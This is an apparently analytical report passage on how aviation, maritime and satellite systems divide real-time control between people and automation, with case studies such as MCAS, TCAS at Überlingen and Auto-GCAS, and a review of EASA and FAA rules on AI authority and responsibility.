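In another version, the ghost plane appeared only when a crash seemed likely or when the next waypoint had been out of sight for 30 seconds. About 84% of participants preferred this to the version that was always visible, but it didn't significantly reduce crashes either. Together, the experiments suggest that real-time advice can help some people with some parts of a task, but they don't show that a learned controller that flies well by itself will also give good advice.

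### MCAS and the limits of blaming AI

Unlike a guidance arrow, some systems take control from the person, who then needs to know that this has happened. Air-Guardian, an experimental system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tracks a pilot's eyes and takes over when the pilot's attention differs from that of its neural network. Mobility Engineering Tech's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* says that the system reduced risk in flight tests but gives no figures. It also mentions feedback that pilots might need a clearer sign of when the system has taken control.

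The best-known case of software working against pilots who did not understand it is the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which followed rules written by engineers and used no AI. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. False sensor readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

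The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Lowering the nose would normally have brought the reading back to normal and stopped MCAS, but with such a large error the reading stayed high however the aircraft was flying. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

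MCAS also had a lot of authority over the stabiliser. One activation could move it by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, and repeated activations could add up. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees. But the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and the faulty sensor also set off several warnings at the same time.

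The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew caught the same error in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

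MCAS had no learned components, which counts against the view that they are the main source of danger in real-time control. Engineers could trace its behaviour to its requirements, and it did what they had specified. Its faults were that it relied on a single sensor and had too much control authority. A learned controller with the same sensor and authority would have been at least as dangerous, and harder to analyse. A run-time monitor would not have helped if it had relied on the same sensor.

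Boeing's redesign of MCAS added limits that would also suit a learned controller. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches off, because two readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is wrong.

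## Collision avoidance from seconds to days

The time available to avoid a collision varies widely, though people usually class collision avoidance as real-time work, alongside steering and holding an aircraft's attitude. Two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute, two ships a quarter of an hour and two satellites several days. The authority people give to software in these tasks doesn't depend on the time available in any simple way.

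### How TCAS chooses a direction

Airlines and aviation authorities began looking for a last defence against mid-air collisions after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Some early systems would have raised too many false alarms near busy airports, and others could not ensure that two aircraft dodged in compatible directions. TCAS, which the United States has required on larger airliners since the end of 1993, addresses both problems with hand-written rules and has no learned components.

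A booklet by the FAA explains how the system works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders send back a reply that usually includes their altitude. It gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. From the replies, it calculates how soon the two aircraft could meet:

time to meeting = distance / closing speed

Two airliners flying towards each other might close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS alerts the pilots to the other aircraft 48 seconds before they would meet, when the aircraft are 12 miles apart. At 35 seconds, or 8.75 miles, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The threshold for a resolution advisory falls to 15 seconds at low altitude, and TCAS issues none below about 1,000 feet.

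Time alone would be a poor guide when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft would be only 0.3 miles apart with 35 seconds left. TCAS therefore sets a minimum distance as well, which is 1.1 miles at these altitudes. It also checks whether the aircraft will be close in height.

TCAS chooses an advisory by projecting the other aircraft's path and comparing the results of climbing and descending. It picks the mildest manoeuvre that provides enough separation, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get that separation without doing so. If both aircraft have TCAS, the one that detects the threat first usually chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other takes the opposite direction.

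The five-second limit on the pilot's response follows from the geometry. TCAS assumes that the pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. This takes 3.1 seconds and gains about 39 feet. With 35 seconds available, the total height gained is

39 + 25 × (35 − 5 − 3.1) ≈ 710 feet

TCAS aims for 600 feet of separation at these altitudes. Each extra second of delay reduces the separation gained by 25 feet, so a pilot who starts after ten seconds gains less than 600 feet.

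According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it. It also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. The protection depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding in the way the software was designed for.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. They collided near Überlingen, and everyone on board died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence of events:

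| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | The pilot starts to descend, and TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain responds two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
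| 13 | | The crew report their descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had already seen the other aircraft, but this didn't help them choose between climbing and descending. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

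By the calculation above, a standard response from the Boeing alone would have taken it more than 700 feet below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. If both crews had followed their advisories, the gap would have been nearly 1,500 feet. Instead, the Tupolev also descended, which cancelled the separation that the Boeing's descent should have created.

BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. It also criticised the rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory, and the air navigation company for years of letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

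The case is difficult for the principle that a human should always keep final authority, because the machine was right. It had also coordinated its advice to the two crews, so if one crew rejected its advice, the other crew's advice became wrong. The controller could not have taken this into account, because most controllers learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it.

The rules now settle the conflict. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. The FAA's booklet allows them to decline if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it, but they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Pilots therefore have much less freedom to reject an advisory than a dispatcher has to reject a suggested route.

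The software also had a flaw. TCAS can reverse an advisory if the other aircraft behaves unexpectedly, but version 7.0 would not do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, names this flaw as a contributory factor in the Überlingen collision and in an accident in Japan the year before the collision. Version 7.1 added a way to recognise the situation. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes tests on more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which a pilot ignores the advisory.

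### How often pilots follow the advice

Pilots may respond poorly to an advisory even when the rule for responding is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports 1,256 initial advisories in radar data from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest parts of Europe, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

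Pilots' responses to advisories are hard to measure. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs more than ten seconds to reverse into an equally fast descent, even if the pilot responds correctly, so a check after eight seconds would count the response as a failure. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski first classified only 38% of advisories as followed. They later added a second method that allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration.

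In the 2021 edition of the study, cited in Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, crews responded correctly in 58.7% of cases. In 29.8% they changed their path but did not reach the required rate, and in the rest they did nothing, overreacted or sometimes went the wrong way. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, only 33.7% of responses were correct.

These figures are imprecise because the radar data updated only every four seconds. The researchers did not investigate why pilots responded as they did, but lack of practice is a plausible reason. The errors matter because aircraft passed each other with more vertical separation when crews followed the advisory correctly.

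Airbus now offers a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, unless they disconnect it and fly by hand. This makes TCAS's advice closer to an action that the pilots can veto. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. The figure shows that pilots accept the mode, but not how much it improves safety.

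Another Airbus function is meant to prevent needless advisories by having the autopilot slow the climb or descent after the first traffic warning. About 65% of the advisories in the European study were instructions to level off. TCAS projects an aircraft's current climb or descent and has no information about the altitude at which the crew intend to stop. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 1,500 feet below another aircraft, but will level off 1,000 feet below it. At its current rate it would reach the other aircraft's height in 30 seconds, which is within the 35-second threshold. If the autopilot slows the climb to 1,000 feet per minute, the projected time becomes 90 seconds and no advisory is necessary.

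The human response appears to be the weakest part of this stage of collision avoidance, and the remedy is more automation. But both Airbus functions use fixed rules to carry out simple manoeuvres, so their success would be little evidence of how a learned component would perform.

### Advisories computed in advance

EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* presents ACAS X, a family of newer systems, as the future of collision avoidance. ACAS X replaces much of TCAS's hand-written logic with a table of advice that a computer works out before the system enters service. The computer starts from the last moment before a possible collision and moves backwards, calculating at each step whether it is better to alert now or wait.

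In an invented example, the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. The chance of collision is 0.1% if the alert comes with 30 seconds left, 0.5% with 20 seconds left, 10% with 10 seconds left, and 50% without an alert. Many threats disappear because the other aircraft levels off, so only 20% of the threats at 30 seconds remain at 20 seconds, and 80% of those remain at 10 seconds.

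| Time left | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | Alert |
| 20 seconds | 1 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 6 | 0.8 × 101 = 80.8 | Alert |
| 30 seconds | 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | Wait |

The best policy is to wait at 30 seconds and alert at 20 if the threat remains. A real table covers a huge number of combinations of height, speed and earlier advice, but in flight the computer only looks up the answer. Engineers can examine the penalties and probabilities used to compute the table and change them if the system alerts too often.

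A neural network can replace a table that is too large for an aircraft's computer. This would put a learned component in a fast control loop, but an unusually convenient one, because its developers already have the right answer for every entry in the table, while nobody has a complete list of right answers for a network that detects runways in camera images.

Developers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range, whereas testing can only sample those inputs. For example, they could prove that the network never advises a climb when another aircraft is just above and closing in.

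Such a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify. It does not establish that the sensors are accurate, that a series of individually reasonable advisories keeps two aircraft apart, or that the pilot will obey. A proof that the Tupolev's TCAS always chose the right direction would not have prevented the collision at Überlingen, because the crew did not follow its advisory.

### Acting without approval

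The automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft, Auto-GCAS, flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond to its warning. One reason not to wait for approval is that hard turns can drain blood from the pilot's head and cause a loss of consciousness. Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* cites Auto-GCAS as the solution to this problem.

The designers' main difficulty is timing, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. The system therefore waits until a pilot who intended to recover would already have done so. Suppose that a jet is losing 150 metres of height a second and can slow its descent by 40 metres a second every second (all these numbers are invented). Once the recovery begins, the jet loses another

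150² / (2 × 40) ≈ 281 metres

If a warning sounds at 900 metres and the pilot takes two seconds to react, the recovery starts at 600 metres and ends more than 300 metres above the ground. The automatic system, which needs half a second to take effect, could activate as late as 400 metres. The jet would lose 75 metres in that half second and 281 in the recovery, clearing the ground by 44 metres. Few pilots who were conscious and aware of the ground would still be diving at 400 metres, so the system would seldom interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is safe.

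Waiting so long also uses up the safety margin. If the terrain map showed the ground 50 metres too low, the jet in this example would crash. Acting earlier would protect against such errors but would interrupt more intentional dives, and annoyed pilots might switch the system off. This is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, with the threshold set by what a competent pilot would do.

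Software can also take over a much smaller part of a recovery. The Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali was running late, and its crew accepted a controller's offer of a more direct approach, which left them too high. They also gave the navigation computer a wrong command, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains in the dark. Its speed brakes were still out when it crashed.

Inagaki's proposed remedy, automatic retraction of the speed brakes at full thrust, leaves the decision to climb with the pilot. The software would only remove a contradiction between two of the pilot's commands, since it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. A needless retraction would do little harm, because the pilot would lose some drag when the engines were already at full thrust. Automating the decision to climb is harder to justify, because the system would need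 reliable terrain data and could send the aircraft into other traffic. Of the four functions described earlier, the brake mechanism automates only part of action implementation.

### Minutes at sea

Ships use the same basic calculation as TCAS but have far more time. Two ships six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes. An officer can watch the other ship on radar, check its lights or heading by eye, and call it on the radio. However, the officer cannot spend all 12 minutes deciding, because a large ship can take minutes to change course enough to avoid a collision.

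TCAS coordinates two aircraft by radio, while ships rely mainly on rules that the officers on both ships know. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, two power-driven ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard (right). If they are crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way, and the second ship should normally hold its course and speed. The second ship may act if the first clearly isn't keeping out of the way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

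These rules are hard to turn into software because they depend on judgement. For example, a ship must act in ample time, but the regulations do not define this in minutes. When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for the second while giving way to the third.

A manoeuvre must also be large enough for the other crew to notice. A route optimiser might select a two-degree turn to avoid a collision with the least fuel, but an officer on the other ship might not see it and could turn the wrong way. A good aid would suggest an earlier, larger turn that the other officer can understand.

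Even with minutes to act, a crew can run out of time while working out what is wrong. In 1967 the captain of the supertanker Torrey Canyon tried to turn away from a reef off Cornwall, but the ship did not respond. According to Harel, the crew had mistakenly selected an unfamiliar steering mode, which disconnected the wheel from the rudder, and the tanker ran aground. An officer trying to avoid another ship would have had the same problem. A clear display of the steering mode might have helped, but an aid that recommended the right course would not have.

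### Days in orbit

Satellite operators can see a possible collision coming days ahead, but they don't know exactly where the two objects will be. They therefore work with a probability. If the uncertainty is equal in both directions across the path of approach, and much larger than the objects themselves, the chance of a collision is roughly

P = (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d the predicted distance between them as they pass, and σ the uncertainty in that distance. In an invented case, R is 10 metres, d is 300 and σ is 200, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,500.

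A day later, better tracking might reduce σ to 50 metres. If the predicted distance is still 300 metres, the chance of collision falls below one in a billion and the operator can skip the manoeuvre. If the new prediction is 100 metres, the chance rises to about 1 in 370. Waiting can therefore spare the operator a needless manoeuvre, as it can with a reroute around storms.

The longer operators wait to move a satellite, the more fuel the move takes. A small change in speed along the orbit shifts the satellite's position by about three times the change multiplied by the time that passes. Moving it one kilometre in 24 hours takes a change of 4 millimetres a second. With three hours left, it takes about 3 centimetres a second, eight times as much. Operators also lose time when the satellite could have been doing its normal work.

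The cost-loss rule from the section on weather gives a threshold for acting. If a manoeuvre costs 2,000 and a collision would cost 20 million (again invented), the operator should move the satellite when the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. The threshold should be lower if the operator also counts harm to others, because a collision scatters debris that can hit more satellites.

Some operators of large constellations let their satellites manoeuvre automatically, even though this work seems ideal for a decision aid that leaves the choice to people. The obvious explanation is the number of close approaches. Suppose that each satellite has two a week and that each takes an hour to study. One satellite then requires two hours of an analyst's time a week, while 5,000 require 10,000 hours, or 250 people working full time, even though each decision can still wait a day. The dispatcher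 who received 30 route suggestions an hour also had too many decisions to study.

Speed is a weaker explanation, because an operator with a single satellite has just as little time before each encounter. But speed matters indirectly, because software that can plan and start a manoeuvre within minutes lets an operator wait for later and better tracking data. A human team has to decide earlier because it needs time to meet, agree and send commands. Automation can therefore reduce needless manoeuvres as well as staff costs.

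High volume alone also does not justify automation. Air traffic controllers handle many aircraft, yet in the systems described earlier they still decide how to keep the aircraft apart. Automatic satellite manoeuvres are easier to accept because a needless one usually uses only a little fuel and interrupts some service. If each false alarm meant abandoning a space station, an operator would have good reason to pay for the analysts.

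Automation does not solve coordination either. If two operators each move their satellite without telling the other, the satellites may still collide, as two aircraft did at Überlingen when both descended. Days of warning are useful only if the operators share their plans or agree in advance which of them will move.

The table compares these tasks. The last two rows have the same time window and the same consequences for each encounter, but differ in who decides.

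| Task | Time window | Cost of a miss | Cost of a needless manoeuvre | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another airliner with TCAS | 15–35 seconds | A mid-air collision | Usually a few hundred feet of altitude and more work for the controller | Software chooses the direction, and the pilot flies it or monitors the autopilot |
| Avoiding the ground with Auto-GCAS | A few seconds | Loss of the aircraft and pilot | An interrupted manoeuvre | The pilot, then software if the pilot does not act |
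| Retracting speed brakes at full thrust (proposed) | Seconds | A failed climb away from the ground | Very little | The pilot decides to climb, and software retracts the brakes |
| Avoiding another ship | Minutes | A collision, possibly with a spill | A short detour, or confusion on the other ship | The officer on watch |
| Moving a single satellite | Hours to days | Loss of the satellite, and debris | A little fuel and lost service | The operator's staff |
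| Moving satellites in some large constellations | Hours to days | Loss of a satellite, and debris | A little fuel and lost service | Software, within limits that the operator sets |

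## How regulators divide authority between people and AI

Aviation companies can't decide alone how much authority to give software, because regulators approve the equipment and set the duties of the people who use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules based on a scale of AI levels, which depend on who makes decisions and who can override them. The FAA has no such scale. Its 2024 roadmap treats AI as a tool and focuses mainly on what the tool's designer must prove.

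### EASA's levels

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA divides AI applications into three levels. At Level 1 (assistance), the software informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the software can choose and carry out actions by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the software has full authority to decide and act.

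Each level has two sub-levels. The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications.

| Level | What the AI does | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Improves what the person perceives | The person, by ignoring it | Pointing out an aircraft the pilot has not seen |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose an action | The person, by ignoring it | Comparing airports for a diversion |
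| 2A: cooperation | Helps the person reach the person's own goal | The person, at any time | Steering the aircraft along a taxi route while the pilot watches |
| 2B: collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal | The person, at any time | A digital air traffic controller that shares a sector with a human |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts under remote monitoring | A remote supervisor | An air taxi that picks a new route in flight |
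| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Nobody | A cargo drone that flies and lands unwatched |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information in the background and has no direct user and no link to a decision.

Some products are easy to place on the scale. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would put the tool at Level 1B. The FAA's SMART would also be at Level 1B, since staff review its suggestions before acting on them.

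Level 2 is harder to interpret because it includes both approval and veto designs. These fail in opposite ways when time is short, as the earlier example with a five-second limit showed.

The scale also covers people overriding software but has no separate level for software that overrides people. Inagaki's take-off computer, which would stop the aircraft when a pilot might hesitate, could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on whether the pilot could override the stop. That distinction might matter little in practice at 140 knots, just below V1.

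The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks even Level 2 goes too far. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its objection to software whose reasoning nobody can follow is strong when applied to learned components. But a complete ban on machine authority would rule out a learned version of even a function that could safely act by itself, such as retracting the speed brakes at full thrust.

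### From concept paper to regulation

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and software that learns from labelled examples or finds patterns in unlabelled data. It excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for the small interception aircraft described earlier.

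The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, controller licences, air traffic management and aerodromes.

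The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments and the second proposal had not appeared.

Work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are non-binding guidance, but according to EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, the agency was already applying earlier ones to certification projects through special conditions.

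The first approvals will probably be for modest functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection, both of which could be at Level 1. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and Level 3B approvals in 2050. Such distant dates are rough guesses at best, but they suggest that early rules will mostly govern decision aids.

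#### Human oversight under the AI Act

EASA's rules must also fit the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Act's requirements for such systems apply to aviation through its own rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

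The European Commission originally expected most of the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An aircraft maker can't plan from these dates alone, because its duties will also depend on EASA's second proposal.

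At Levels 1 and 2, a person is present to oversee the software and can ignore or override it, but at Level 3 no such person is present. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes how EASA's draft tries to provide oversight at Level 3. Under "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human.

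Remote oversight has the same weakness that Itoh noted in requests for help, which is that a system that misreads the situation won't send an alert. Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance, and both can fail if the monitor shares a faulty sensor with the system it watches.

Whether delegated oversight counts as human oversight is also debatable. The best argument that it does is probably that people exercise their judgement in advance, when they decide what the monitor will permit. This is Inagaki's idea of prior approval again, and it has the same limit.

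### The FAA's tool and its designer

In its roadmap, the FAA approaches the division of authority from the designer's side. One principle is to avoid personification, because describing software as if it were a person makes it unclear who is responsible for safety. Under this principle, AI can do the work of an autopilot but can't be a copilot or a member of the crew. The FAA also avoids speaking of "trust" in AI.

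There is also a practical reason to avoid describing software as a colleague. Pilots need to know an automated system's modes and how it can fail, and software fails differently from people. A pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to notice an absurd instruction or to hesitate when it is unsure. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" is the kind of language the FAA wants to avoid.

The two agencies differ less over what they would approve. The FAA expects existing regulations to cover software that stops learning before it enters service, once there are new methods of showing compliance, but says software that keeps learning may need new regulations. EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit learning during certified operations. Developers must retrain the software offline and introduce each update through a controlled process.

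The FAA gains experience through individual projects, tailors requirements to each, and starts with applications where failure would do little harm. It calls its roadmap a living document but does not seem to have published a second version. Its June 2026 report on airborne AI still recommends new AI-specific standards.

### Where cost and time come in

EASA's levels depend on authority alone, and a separate scale covers how serious an error could be. A safety assessment assigns each function or component an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The more serious the possible failure, the more evidence the developer must provide.

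In its 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept components trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. This would exclude a learned component at level A, however much authority the pilot kept. For example, a neural network that told pilots to climb or descend would be only at Level 1B on the authority scale if the pilots flew the manoeuvre themselves, but it could still be unacceptable because of the harm a wrong instruction might cause.

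The FAA similarly suggests beginning with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Its requirements also depend on the aircraft and how it is used. Level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone crash, whereas scheduled passenger flights require the highest level of safety. A learned attitude controller could therefore enter service on drones long before an airline could use one, even though it would be in the fast loop in both cases, because a failure on a small drone would do much less harm.

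EASA's latest draft would also give a system some credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. Under the draft, a system that clearly makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be most catastrophic.

This might be reasonable, since TCAS, for example, prevents far more near-collisions than it causes. The idea brings certification closer to the expected-loss comparison of Sheridan and Parasuraman. But a developer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had been used much in service, and a lower assurance level means less evidence that the software works as intended. The draft would let developers collect some data in "shadow operations", which could show how often the software is right,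 but probably not how people would behave once they relied on it.

Neither agency's scale accounts for how long a person has to respond. A route suggestion made two hours ahead and a "climb" instruction with five seconds to respond can both be at EASA's Level 1B. Their assurance levels will probably differ, but because of the harm an error could do rather than the time available to catch it.

Time can still affect the assurance level indirectly, through developers' assumptions about how quickly the crew will respond. If they assume that pilots will correct a fault within four seconds, as Boeing did for MCAS, the fault looks less serious than if they assume ten. This assumption may then matter more than the level of authority, but it is much harder to see from the classification alone.

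EASA's conference paper addresses the problem in more general terms. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The developer of a Level 2 system could answer by measuring how many seconds the user has to override an action and how often trained users manage it in that time.

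The paper also has a sensible rule for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk. This rule is similar to the usual view's argument that a human check makes AI safer, but it requires much more than a person with time to look. A dispatcher who can check only half of the tool's suggestions would not meet it.

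### Authority without responsibility

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued at a conference in San Diego that aviation's rules give authority and responsibility to different parties (Aerospace America, 2026). FAA regulation Part 91.3 makes the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, legally responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much automation is in use. A pilot can therefore give authority to software and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

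People are often responsible for work they don't do themselves, as a captain is for a landing that the first officer flies. But a first officer can explain a plan in advance and say when something is going wrong. Pritchett complains that most automation can't recognise its own limits and ask for help. This leaves the supervisor with the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered impossible.

Pritchett also rejects the claim that pilot error justifies more automation. She says technical problems arise on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with them. Just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots can't resolve.

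The accident figures alone can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a million flights include 200,000 with a malfunction and two accidents, one of which follows a malfunction. Half of the accidents involve a problem that the pilots failed to resolve, but pilots coped with the other 199,999 malfunctions, and software that replaced them would have to do the same. Many of those malfunctions were no doubt trivial, so the 20% malfunction rate doesn't show how many accidents the pilots prevented.

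Pritchett wants automation to act like a good teammate by announcing what it is doing, briefly explaining its strategy and asking for help near its limits. The FAA would object to the word "teammate", but designers could provide all of this through displays and alerts without treating the software as a person. Explanations would still take time, so they would help a crew planning a diversion more than one responding to a collision warning.

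The FAA's roadmap answers part of her objection. It says that as automation takes over people's work, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer, who must state which duties remain with people, and that the software is never accountable. By this principle, the designer of MCAS would be responsible for relying on one sensor, and it would be hard to blame pilots for failing to manage a system that their manuals did not describe. But the roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and it does not remove the pilot's legal responsibility under Part 91.3.

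EASA keeps the user responsible at Levels 1 and 2. This is reasonable at Level 1, where the user makes every decision, provided that the user can judge the advice. At Level 2, the software may act first while the user remains accountable for the operation, an arrangement that Pritchett criticises. The operator in the earlier example, with five seconds to veto each proposal, would be accountable for all the bad proposals but could stop only about one in six of them.

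EASA's 2024 paper acknowledges that giving software full authority at Level 3 may require changes to who is accountable. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that certifying an air taxi's software is not enough, and that rules must also define the software's authority and assign responsibility for harm caused by automated decisions. EASA's September 2026 paper also leaves the matter open, listing "who remains responsible" for the decisions of advanced automation among the questions for authorities to ask.
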